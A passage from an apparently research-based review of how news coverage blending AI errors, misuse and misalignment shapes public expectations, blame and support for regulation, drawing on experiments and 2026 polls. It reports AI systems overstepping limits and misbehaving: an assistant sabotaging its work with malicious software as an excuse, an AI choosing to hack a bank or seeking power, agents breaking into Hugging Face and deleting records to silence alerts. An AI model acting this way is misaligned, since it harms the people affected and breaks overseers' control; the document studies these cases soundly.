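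RiskNet gives some idea of how often each kind of failure appears in the news. Lack of capability or robustness was the most common sub-category (about 20 percent), followed by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18 percent) and fraud and manipulation (12 percent). AI that pursues its own goals was not among the six most common, the smallest of which made up about 6 percent. Reported incidents therefore seem to be mostly unreliability and misuse. This is only a rough guide, because the model that assigned the labels was not very good at sub-categories (its F1 score was 0.58) and about two-thirds of the reports came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI.

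The labels for cause are better, but not good enough to measure merging. Human experts agreed fairly well when they labelled a sample of incidents, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model that Zhang and colleagues used to label the full dataset correctly identified who caused the harm 80 percent of the time and whether it was intentional 78 percent of the time. If those errors were unrelated, it would get both right in only about 63 percent of cases. A researcher using these labels could easily mistake the model's errors for merging by journalists.

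A bigger problem is that RiskNet labels incidents rather than the individual articles in which merging happens. The model read up to five news summaries for each incident and produced one set of labels, so any disagreement between newspapers was lost. Each article also belongs to exactly one incident, so RiskNet cannot represent a story that mentions several. Zhang and colleagues also set aside articles that discuss AI risk without enough detail about a particular event. In a random sample of 2,000 articles about AI, they found 407 such discussions and only 193 reports of specific incidents. Opinion pieces and general explainers, where writers are likely to combine different failures, often belong to the excluded group.

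The links between reports and incidents would still save a great deal of work. Around 70 percent of the incidents have at least two reports, so researchers could pick a well-documented event and compare how different outlets explained it. They would need to choose the articles at random, because a critic who looks for misleading headlines will find some even if they are rare. Freezenet's collection of headlines about Grok's apology, for example, shows that misleading headlines exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

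## Do people who learn of one AI failure expect others?

Merged coverage matters mainly if it changes what readers believe, and it could change how likely they think other AI systems are to fail. Psychologists call this generalisation, or spillover: people learn of one system's failure and expect others to fail too. Experiments show that people do this, often more readily with AI than with humans. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether people who hear that an AI invented a court ruling become more likely to expect an AI to escape human control.

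### From one algorithm to the next

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, in which people generalised an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human's. One study adapted a real news story about a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy. The state had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Each of the 205 participants read that either an algorithm or a person had made the cut, then rated how likely the same kind of decision-maker was to get disability benefits wrong in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same size in a nationally representative US sample and among people with a background in technology.

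That study had no comparison group that read a story without a failure, so some of the gap could come from participants' existing belief that algorithms are bad at this work. In later studies, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35 to 40 percent of such calculations are wrong, and the gap remained. This makes that explanation less likely, but participants could still have assumed that algorithms made more than their share of the errors.

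Longoni and colleagues think people generalise more from an AI system's failure than from a person's because they see AI systems as one group with similar members. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people doing the same job (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for about 70 percent of the gap in expected failures. Participants who did better on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as much as those who did worse.

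The effect disappeared when participants read that different states' algorithms came from different contractors and "share very few similarities". The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating of 4.45 for a person. This supports the explanation, but the note was so emphatic that it was almost an instruction not to generalise, and news stories rarely contain anything like it.

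The effect also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. This result is weaker evidence, because participants may have expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

If people generalise because AI systems seem alike, a list such as Digital Watch's five "rogue chatbots" should encourage them to do so, because it groups systems from four companies together. Longoni and colleagues did not test lists. Their note also distinguished between systems rather than between kinds of failure. An article could explain clearly that one chatbot invented a citation and another obeyed a fraudster, and still leave readers thinking that all chatbots are alike.

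Generalising from one AI failure to others is sometimes justified. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy or build their algorithms separately, so a fault in one is weak evidence of a fault in another. But many newer products share an underlying model. Someone who read about PocketOS and began to worry about other coding tools that run Claude Opus 4.6 would be making a reasonable inference.

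Three of the studies looked at what people might do as a result. In one, 201 people who had or were expecting children read about a failure in calculating a family benefit, then imagined needing the benefit themselves. Some read that an algorithm had failed, and others that a person had. The first group was less willing to apply in a state that used an algorithm than the second group was in a state that used a person. Real families who reacted this way could lose money they are entitled to. But avoiding a service is different from supporting a law to regulate it.

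### When one AI behaves badly

The algorithms in those studies made mistakes, whereas *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied deliberate wrongdoing. In its story, an office assistant downloads malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. When the assistant is an AI, this is misalignment. In the comparison version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and continues working.

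In the first experiment, 720 participants read about either a chatbot assistant or a human one, then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to do various immoral things. The sabotage story made participants expect more immoral behavior from both kinds of assistant. On a 7-point scale, the average rating rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for humans. The rise was larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

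The results differed in the second experiment, which had 684 participants. The assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general".

| Group rated | After the neutral story | After the sabotage story |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general, when Ezal was an AI | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general, when Ezal was a human | 4.05 | 4.15 (not a significant change) |

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, because people held one AI's behaviour against all AIs but did not do the same with humans. The term refers to how the ratings changed, since even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. Participants may have already known so much about human wrongdoing that one more example did not change their view. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people lack settled views of AI and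 also see AIs as more alike, but did not test either explanation. They also changed several things between the experiments, including the name and the breadth of the group, so it is unclear which change mattered.

These results suggest that a story about one misaligned agent could make readers suspicious of unrelated AI products. They are weaker evidence about stories in which a system merely made an error, because readers of the sabotage story were told outright what the assistant intended. Coverage that makes an error sound intentional might cause the same reaction, but the experiments didn't test whether such coverage convinces readers that the error was intentional.

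### Why AI errors might spread further

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. They ran four experiments in different settings, each comparing an AI error with a similar human one, and again found that people generalised more from the AI error. People appear to do this because they think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

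The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people generalise because they think AI systems are alike, reporters could limit this by explaining how the systems differ. If they generalise because they think AI cannot learn, it might help to report that the developer has found and fixed the fault, provided the fix is real, unlike the one outlets reported for Grok.

Inflexibility explains only why people would expect the same system to repeat an error. To expect the error from a different system, they must also think the two systems share the fault, so the explanations may work together.

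Distrust does not always spread to everything involved in a failure. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants trusted a human technician less after the technician failed, but their trust in the AI the technician used did not drop significantly, though a small drop could have gone undetected. The result suggests that a story about a human failure, such as one about the Binance engineer who fell for a fake job interview, may not make readers distrust the AI tool involved.

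### From a silly mistake to general incompetence

When an AI system fails, people also draw conclusions about its other abilities. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI by what humans find easy or hard. If a person cannot do simple arithmetic, it is reasonable to doubt that they can do calculus. The same inference can be wrong for AI, which may fail at tasks humans find easy and succeed at tasks most humans find hard.

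Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, an old model even then, got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the average person, and its success did not correlate with how hard humans found a problem. Participants estimated its chance of solving one problem, saw how it did on another, and revised their estimate. They lowered it more when the model had failed on a problem that humans find easy than when it had failed on a hard one.

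A field experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Parents and expectant parents saw wrong answers that other parents had rated as equally useless but not equally understandable. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat doesn't help but is at least about car seats, whereas advice on baby food seems absurd. Of the participants who saw the stranger errors, 39 percent later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who saw the more understandable errors. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some people put off by an odd mistake were rejecting a good tool.

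When coverage merges different kinds of AI failure, the stories about errors could therefore reduce the fear of losing control of AI as well as add to it. Someone who reads that a chatbot answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food may doubt that AI could break into Hugging Face. Misalignment is most dangerous in a competent system, so readers who conclude that AI is generally incompetent may find the danger less believable. Dreyfuss and Raux measured trust and use, not fear, so this is a guess.

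In another of their experiments, participants repeatedly assigned easy and hard mathematics problems to either an AI or a human, and saw the result each time. The best strategy was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the AI had a name, appeared to type its answers and was described in the active voice, 34 percent of participants ended up giving it both kinds, compared with 15 percent when it was a nameless "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people. The experiment also changed all these features together, so it cannot isolate the effect of agentive wording. But it does suggest that making an AI seem human encourages people to draw broad conclusions from its record, including favourable ones.

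### How far do these inferences reach?

Other experiments show that people generalise only partly from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. If participants' estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. About a third of the difference therefore carried over, even between tasks as different as grammar checking and travel planning.

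Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found less carry-over from one answer to another. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked for the estimate again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They changed it mainly when the questions seemed related. In Dreyfuss and Raux's summary, people generalise from mathematics to physics but not to literature.

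The difference may come from the amount of evidence. Participants in the Biswas experiment completed 30 trials with the same AI, while those in the Vafa experiment saw a single answer before each revision. A headline is also a single piece of evidence, though usually more memorable than an answer to an exam question.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) also found that people distinguish between tasks to some extent. When an AI gave confident wrong answers to either mathematics or trivia questions, people's trust in its answers to that type of question differed from their trust in its answers to the other. If people often judge an AI's mathematics and trivia answers separately, it would be rash to assume that they connect an invented citation with an AI escaping human control.

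### From one kind of failure to another

None of the studies cited here directly tests that connection. Longoni and colleagues asked people about another system making the same error in the same kind of work. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) examined whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, it does. But poor performance is a reliability failure, and the study examined whether people would use the other algorithms, not whether they feared those algorithms would pursue unintended aims.

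Manoli and colleagues come a little closer, because they asked about many kinds of immoral behaviour besides sabotage. Participants who had read about malicious software rated AIs as more likely to act immorally overall. But the researchers averaged the answers, so the published figures do not show how much of the increase came from behaviour unlike the sabotage in the story. These participants were also generalising from one kind of misconduct to another, whereas readers of merged coverage might be generalising from an unintentional error to misconduct.

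*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest to testing whether learning of one type of AI failure leads people to expect others. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, and found no consistent sign that it does.

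The catastrophe headlines clearly raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale. Their effect on beliefs about immediate harms was weaker. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was not significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Other measures moved in different directions or not at all. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, overstates these mixed results when it concludes that hearing about existential risk "seems to clearly increase" concern about immediate risk.

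The study falls short as a test of merging in two other ways. The results that Hoes and Gilardi discuss show how coverage of catastrophe affects views of immediate harms, while the worry about merged coverage is mostly that everyday failures will affect views of catastrophe. Their "immediate" category also includes bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses, so it combines misuse, reliability failures and the effects of systems that work as intended. Still, participants' ratings of immediate and existential risks formed two separate clusters, which suggests that people do not see all AI dangers as the same.

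Another experiment suggests that a single story can raise concern about AI in general. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one story about a risk such as biased face recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Every story increased concern about "AI risks", and stories about an individual victim did so more than statistics. But someone who reports more concern about AI risks after reading about a deepfake victim may be thinking only of deepfakes.

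Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. Each participant would read a story about an invented citation, a cloned voice or an agent that deleted records to silence its alerts, then estimate how likely AI systems are to fail in each of the three ways. Some would read a clear account, and others would read a vague account of the same events under the headline "AI goes rogue". If readers of the vague citation story expected more disobedient agents than readers of the clear one, the difference would be due to the wording. A control group that read about something other than AI would show whether either version had changed people's expectations.

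## Whom do people blame when they are told what kind of failure it was?

People who read about an AI failure may judge whose fault it was, as well as what AI might do next. In experiments, they mostly blame whoever chose the harmful act, so they do distinguish misuse from misalignment when a story makes the difference clear. They often blame the AI, but they can blame a careless developer even more. The evidence that a phrase such as "going rogue" shifts blame away from companies is much weaker than the phrase's critics suggest.

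### One hacked bank, five versions

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments based on a single story in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. British and American participants rated how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing another.

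The main comparison had just over 50 people per version. In the misuse version, Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts, and participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI, 82 to 62. In a misalignment version, Brown asked it only to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack the bank. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause in this version, 80 to 51. In a more extreme version, Brown only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign. The AI, which had come to value influence over society, decided that money would help it gain that influence. The ratings hardly changed, at 78 for the AI and 48 for Brown.

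Blame ratings followed the same pattern. The table also includes a later experiment, with about 80 people per version, that added the AI's developer to the story.

| What happened in the story | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI seeks power and chooses hacking | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
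| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer had skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The AI itself broke into the bank in all of these versions, so its closeness to the harm cannot explain why its ratings changed. Cheung and colleagues had earlier found that when both characters are human, people usually see the one who carries out an order as more of a cause than the one who gives it. Carro and Lagnado's participants instead saw the human who gave the order as more of a cause than the AI that carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI under orders has little freedom to refuse. They did not measure this directly, but in their first experiment, 26 percent of participants' explanations for their ratings of the misalignment story mentioned intent or foresight, and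 20 percent mentioned autonomy.

Participants blamed an AI that took a forbidden route to an assigned goal, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, about as much as one that wanted power for itself. The averages differed by less than one point, although a safety researcher would see a large difference between the two systems. Groups of this size could have missed a real difference of several points, but there is no sign of a large one. Blame may also be the wrong measure of whether people see a difference, because someone could blame both systems equally and still think the power-seeking one more dangerous to leave running.

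Brown's ratings are odd too, because participants blamed him about as much for mentioning his political ambitions as for asking an AI to make money quickly. Perhaps they thought the only human in the story must be partly at fault, or perhaps those who were unsure chose the middle of the scale.

Another experiment swapped the roles. When the AI ordered Brown to hack the bank and he did it, participants gave Brown about 87 points of blame and the AI 57. Brown had also received 87 when he gave the order. When the AI asked only for money and Brown chose to hack the bank, his blame rose to 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. People therefore blame an AI for its choices, but less than they blame a human.

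### What happens when the developer is in the story

In the misuse version with a developer, the company's own tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the misalignment version, the company had not done enough security testing, and Brown had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions. They did not treat the AI's decision in the misalignment version as an excuse for the company, and blamed the company more than the AI that had robbed the bank, 82 to 68.

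Adding the developer also seems to have reduced the blame on Brown, which fell from 50 to 36 in the misalignment version even though he had now gone shopping instead of watching the AI. The AI's blame did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human party shifts blame away from the other humans but not from the AI. They may be right, but this compares two separate experiments, and the participants in the later one were on average more than eight years older.

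The developer had also clearly done something wrong in both versions. A harder test would use a company that had tested carefully but still failed to foresee the hacking. Most companies would describe themselves this way after an incident.

The last experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the misalignment version, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame and the model 70, while Brown's blame fell to 28. So more technical detail can make the people in a story look less responsible. An explainer that separates a model from its harness, as Newport's does, could have this effect, though Newport partly avoids it by blaming OpenAI directly.

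These experiments are good evidence that people can tell misuse from misalignment when they have the facts. Nobody read a vague version in which an AI simply "hacked a bank" after talking to a user, so the experiments don't show what people assume when the facts are missing. In the misalignment story, the AI "figured out on its own" what to do, "took the initiative" and "decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts. Some of the blame it received could be due to this strongly agentive wording rather than to the facts.

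### Where does an honest mistake fit?

None of Carro and Lagnado's stories contains a plain reliability failure, because the AI is a skilful hacker whenever it attacks the bank. In a story with such a failure, Brown might ask the AI to move his own savings, and the AI might confuse two account numbers and empty a stranger's account. Without a story like this, the experiments cannot show whether people distinguish errors from misalignment, two types of failure that Bengio and colleagues group together as malfunctions.

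Other researchers have used stories closer to reliability failures. In Petersen and Almor (2025), *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. On a scale from 1 to 100, the students rated the company's responsibility at 70 on average, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 43.

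Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, based stories on real incidents, including a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas and a system that put high-status staff first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. The 180 participants in Joo's first study divided responsibility by percentage, on average giving about 40 percent to the programmers, 35 percent to the company, 17 percent to the government and 8 percent to the AI. The scales are too different for a direct comparison with the bank story, but in both studies people held the makers of a faulty system more responsible than the system.

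In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. In one case, an AI deleted important business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. This case resembles the PocketOS deletion and is just as hard to classify.

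Jurors gave the AI some of the fault in 37 percent of their judgments of the deletion, but in under 10 percent of their judgments of a case in which an AI's diet plan harmed a man with a history of kidney problems. Both cases could pass for reliability failures, so the type of failure does not explain the gap. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the deletion story, but not the diet story, so that the company contributed to the harm. The AI in the diet story had also advised seeing a doctor.

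Jurors interpreted the same facts differently. One gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the deletion because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Most jurors did not blame the AI in either of their two cases, while 36 percent blamed it in at least one.

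### The case against "going rogue"

Critics argue that people who think an AI acted by itself will hold its makers less responsible. In August 2026, after the AI Security Institute reported that agents had attacked real people and organisations, Ahmed (2026) wrote in the Fortune column *'Going rogue'* that language implying that an AI acted by itself is "convenient" for AI companies. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that responsibility looks more ambiguous when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the extreme possibility that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Khlaaf's complaint about OpenAI was an instance of this argument.

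Ahmed quotes two academics in support, but neither quite makes this point. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said that phrases such as "going rogue" make AI harder to control, which is a different worry. Seth also said that the agents in "the Anthropic case" were doing exactly what people had told them to do. Whether or not that fairly describes Anthropic's incidents, it does not fit the incident in Ahmed's column, where an agent invented people without being told to deceive anyone.

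In March, months before the summer's headlines about rogue agents, Fortune reported that Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, had complained of a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each say that it is not yet clear who is responsible. Companies can make that claim even in dry technical language.

Brookings also notes that the word "hallucination" covers very different problems, including missing source material, unclear prompts and tampering with the training data. This point is more directly relevant to merging, because tampering could be misuse, while the others are more likely to be reliability failures. Anyone can check how people use the word, but testing the claim about blame requires an experiment, and Brookings does not cite one.

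### Does the wording change who gets the blame?

Petersen and Almor tested the claim directly. Half of their students read a version of the Dr. A.I. story that described the AI as the one acting, and half read one that described it as a tool the company used. The average ratings of the AI, the company and the patients did not differ between the two versions.

Petersen and Almor found differences only when their statistical model accounted for the students' self-reported experience with AI. In that analysis, agentive wording led students with little experience to hold the AI more responsible. Petersen and Almor also report that this wording led students in general to hold the company less responsible, and conclude that such language is dangerous.

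That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The study measured experience with a single self-rating, and at least half of the students rated themselves 10 or below out of 100. "Higher experience" therefore means above average for a group of mainly first- and second-year undergraduates. The main results are only just statistically significant (p values of about 0.03, where the usual limit is 0.05). The study also modeled three parties separately and compared several possible models, which gave it more than one chance to find such a result.

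The finding about the company is also hard to interpret. Petersen and Almor write that the effect was stronger among students with more experience. But the statistics they report for the wording and for how its effect changes with experience have opposite signs, which would normally mean the effect weakened or reversed as experience increased.

A much larger experiment found little or no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some people read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various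 harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which can distinguish evidence that there is no effect from a failure to find one. When the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on any of these three rankings. For language models alone, the results were inconclusive for the user and the AI but favoured no effect for the developer, the party that matters most to the critics.

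Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's impact on society and less faith in safety testing, so a single reading session can change some opinions. But the evidence favoured little or no change in how they ranked the responsibility of users and developers.

However, Hou and colleagues varied the wording of background articles, not the description of the incident people were judging. A headline about a rogue AI describes the incident itself, so Petersen and Almor's small experiment is closer to the real situation in that respect. Neither study tested the word "rogue" or could detect an effect that builds up over years of headlines.

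### Making the AI seem human

Joo went further than changing a verb and gave the AI a human identity. In one experiment with 163 people, some participants read about an AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking, owned a dog and loved Star Wars. They blamed the AI more than participants who read about a nameless program did, but they did not blame the company, the programmers or the government significantly less.

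In a later experiment with 101 people, the AI was "Tony", who played the guitar, and participants had to divide 100 percent of the responsibility. The AI's share rose and the company's fell, but because the total was fixed, any increase for the AI had to lower someone else's share. Neither result would have been significant with ordinary two-tailed tests. Joo used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach because they count only differences in the expected direction. Joo had expected someone to benefit but had not predicted that it would be the company. Joo urges caution and notes that the company still received more blame than the AI.

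Other studies also found that people give an AI some responsibility. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, a 2020 experiment, participants held an AI more responsible for a work of art when the story presented it as an artist than when it presented it as an artist's tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants gave an AI assistant a share of the responsibility even though most described it as a tool. If people can hold a tool partly responsible, replacing "agent" with "tool" in a news story may not change their judgment much.

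It is also unclear whether people blame AI because they generally think of it as human. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors how far the AI systems they used every day could plan, control themselves or feel pain and pleasure. The answers had almost no relationship to how much fault the jurors had assigned to the AI. Joo asked about the particular AI in the story and found a clearer link, so blame may depend on how people picture the specific system involved.

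These experiments support half of the critics' argument. Presenting an AI as a person can make people blame it more, but there is little sign that they then blame the company less. People can blame both, as in the bank story, where participants gave high blame ratings to the AI and its developer.

Leaving out what the company did may affect blame more than the choice of verb. Someone who never learns that OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards has one less reason to blame OpenAI. Readers of Nolan's Fortune article, which included that fact under a "rogue" headline, may blame OpenAI more than readers of the first Reuters report, which left it out. No experiment cited here tests this. Carro and Lagnado asked about the developer only when their story described its conduct, so they had no ratings of the developer from people who weren't told what it had done.

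### When the AI cannot take the blame

The evidence is better for something close to Crawford's shell game. After the jurors had made their first judgments, Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. The jurors then had to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company. The company had deployed the system, so one might expect it to take over the AI's share.

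The victim, the user or both ended up with more fault than before in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. Much of this increase could be arithmetic, because a juror who scales up everyone else's share to replace the AI's will increase the victim's and user's shares too. But in 26 of the 95 judgments where this could be calculated, the victim or the user gained more than scaling up would explain.

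One juror originally assigned 40 percent of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the company, 35 percent to the user, 15 percent to the AI and 10 percent to the victim. After learning only that the AI could not be at fault, the juror lowered the company's share to 30 percent and raised the user's to 45 percent and the victim's to 25 percent.

How much this would cost a real victim depends on liability law, but it suggests how blaming the AI could help a company even if readers do not excuse the company at first. The experiment did not vary the wording, so it cannot show that headlines about rogue AI start this process. Some jurors drew the opposite conclusion. One gave the AI's share to the company that made it, reasoning that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

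## Does the kind of failure people have in mind change which policies they support?

People who blame a company for an AI failure don't necessarily want a new law. In the United States, most people support almost any AI safety measure pollsters describe, from independent testing to an off switch. This makes it hard to tell whether the kind of failure people have in mind affects their support. People worried about voice-cloning scams and people worried about disobedient AI agents can support the same measure, and pollsters rarely ask them why.

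### Two dangers in one question

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 78 percent preferred mandatory safety and security standards, while 8 percent preferred no regulation. Given a choice between standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66 percent chose standards and 21 percent chose the ban.

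The standards would make companies guard against extreme risks. The institute's two examples were the use of AI to create bioweapons, which is misuse, and AI evading human control, which most people would take to mean misalignment. Voters who cared about only one of these had to accept or reject both together, so it is unclear from the 78 percent figure which danger persuaded supporters.

The no-regulation option made the choice more one-sided because it left users solely responsible for illegal activity. This addresses misuse, though perhaps weakly, but it doesn't address an agent that breaks into another company without anyone telling it to. Voters who pictured that kind of failure therefore had only one sensible option.

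The AI Policy Institute's own summaries differ too. Its report describes guardrails to stop people using AI to make bioweapons, but its website describes preventing AI "from creating bioweapons or evading human control". The website's wording leaves out the person who wants the weapon, so both dangers sound like things an AI does by itself. The institute published the full question separately. Whichever summary is closer to it, someone who sees only the website will read about one kind of danger where the report describes two.

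Other questions in the same poll were about control alone. About 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84 percent agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address. Only 59 percent supported national-security testing of the most capable models. These questions are too different to show whether voters fear runaway AI more than hostile states. The statements about control described goals, and people tend to agree with a statement that sounds reasonable and doesn't require them to give anything up. The testing question was about a specific job for the government.

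Support also depended heavily on the alternative. Voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63 percent to 17 percent, although the same voters had rejected the ban in favour of standards. In another pair of questions, 57 percent wanted to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules. That fell to 38 percent when the alternative included guardrails, with the wording of the ban unchanged. A researcher testing whether failure type affects support would have to rule out the effect of the options offered.

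A week later, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about particular rules. In its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent supported making companies publish their safety test results, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Eighty percent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. The questions did not specify what kind of risk.

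People can favour safety reviews without having any particular failure in mind. When Verasight asked these respondents whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in move opinion?

Polls taken before OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 cannot show how the public reacted to the break-in. Pollsters often publish weeks after they finish interviewing, so a poll published after the admission may have been taken before it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 10 August, but its last interviews were on 19 July, two days before the admission.

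Annenberg, part of the University of Pennsylvania, asked about 1,300 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65 percent said too little, compared with 68 percent in June and July. The change was not statistically significant, even though the PocketOS deletion happened in between.

The survey could detect changes in opinion, since opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 percent to 61 percent over the same four months. Most of the respondents were the same people both times, so different samples cannot easily explain the rise. Opinions about regulation in general hardly moved, perhaps because the question is too general to register a new worry. Someone who already thinks the government is doing too little has no stronger answer to give.

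*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a Rutgers-led survey of 5,154 adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August. The news broke during the survey, on 21 July. Overall, 59 percent of respondents wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Comparing answers from before and after the news would be an easy way to look for a reaction, though late respondents might differ from early ones. The published summary gives only the combined figures.

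Polls published in the autumn also showed strong support for regulation:

- In September, Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that half of the voters in a new poll thought AI was moving too fast.
- In early October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quoted a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters wanted new government regulations for AI.
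- At the end of October, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reported that voters in those states preferred safety measures to winning the AI race.

The best comparison over time comes from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October. It found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. The break-in by OpenAI's agents may have contributed to the rise, but so may other events in those ten months. Annenberg also found a small increase before the break-in. If that increase was real, its pace was about the same, so a slow drift towards regulation could explain Navigator Research's result even if the break-in had no effect.

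| Poll | Interviews | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February to 20 March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Verasight | 18 to 19 June | Independent review before release | 89% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% |
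| Rutgers University | 5 July to 1 August | Strict or minimal regulation | 59% to 25% |
| Navigator Research | Published 21 October | More or less regulation | 66% to 12% |

The results differ mainly because the questions do, so reading down the table as a trend would be a mistake.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, did separate two kinds of danger. It found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". So people can rank misuse above a threat from AI itself when a poll asks about the two separately.

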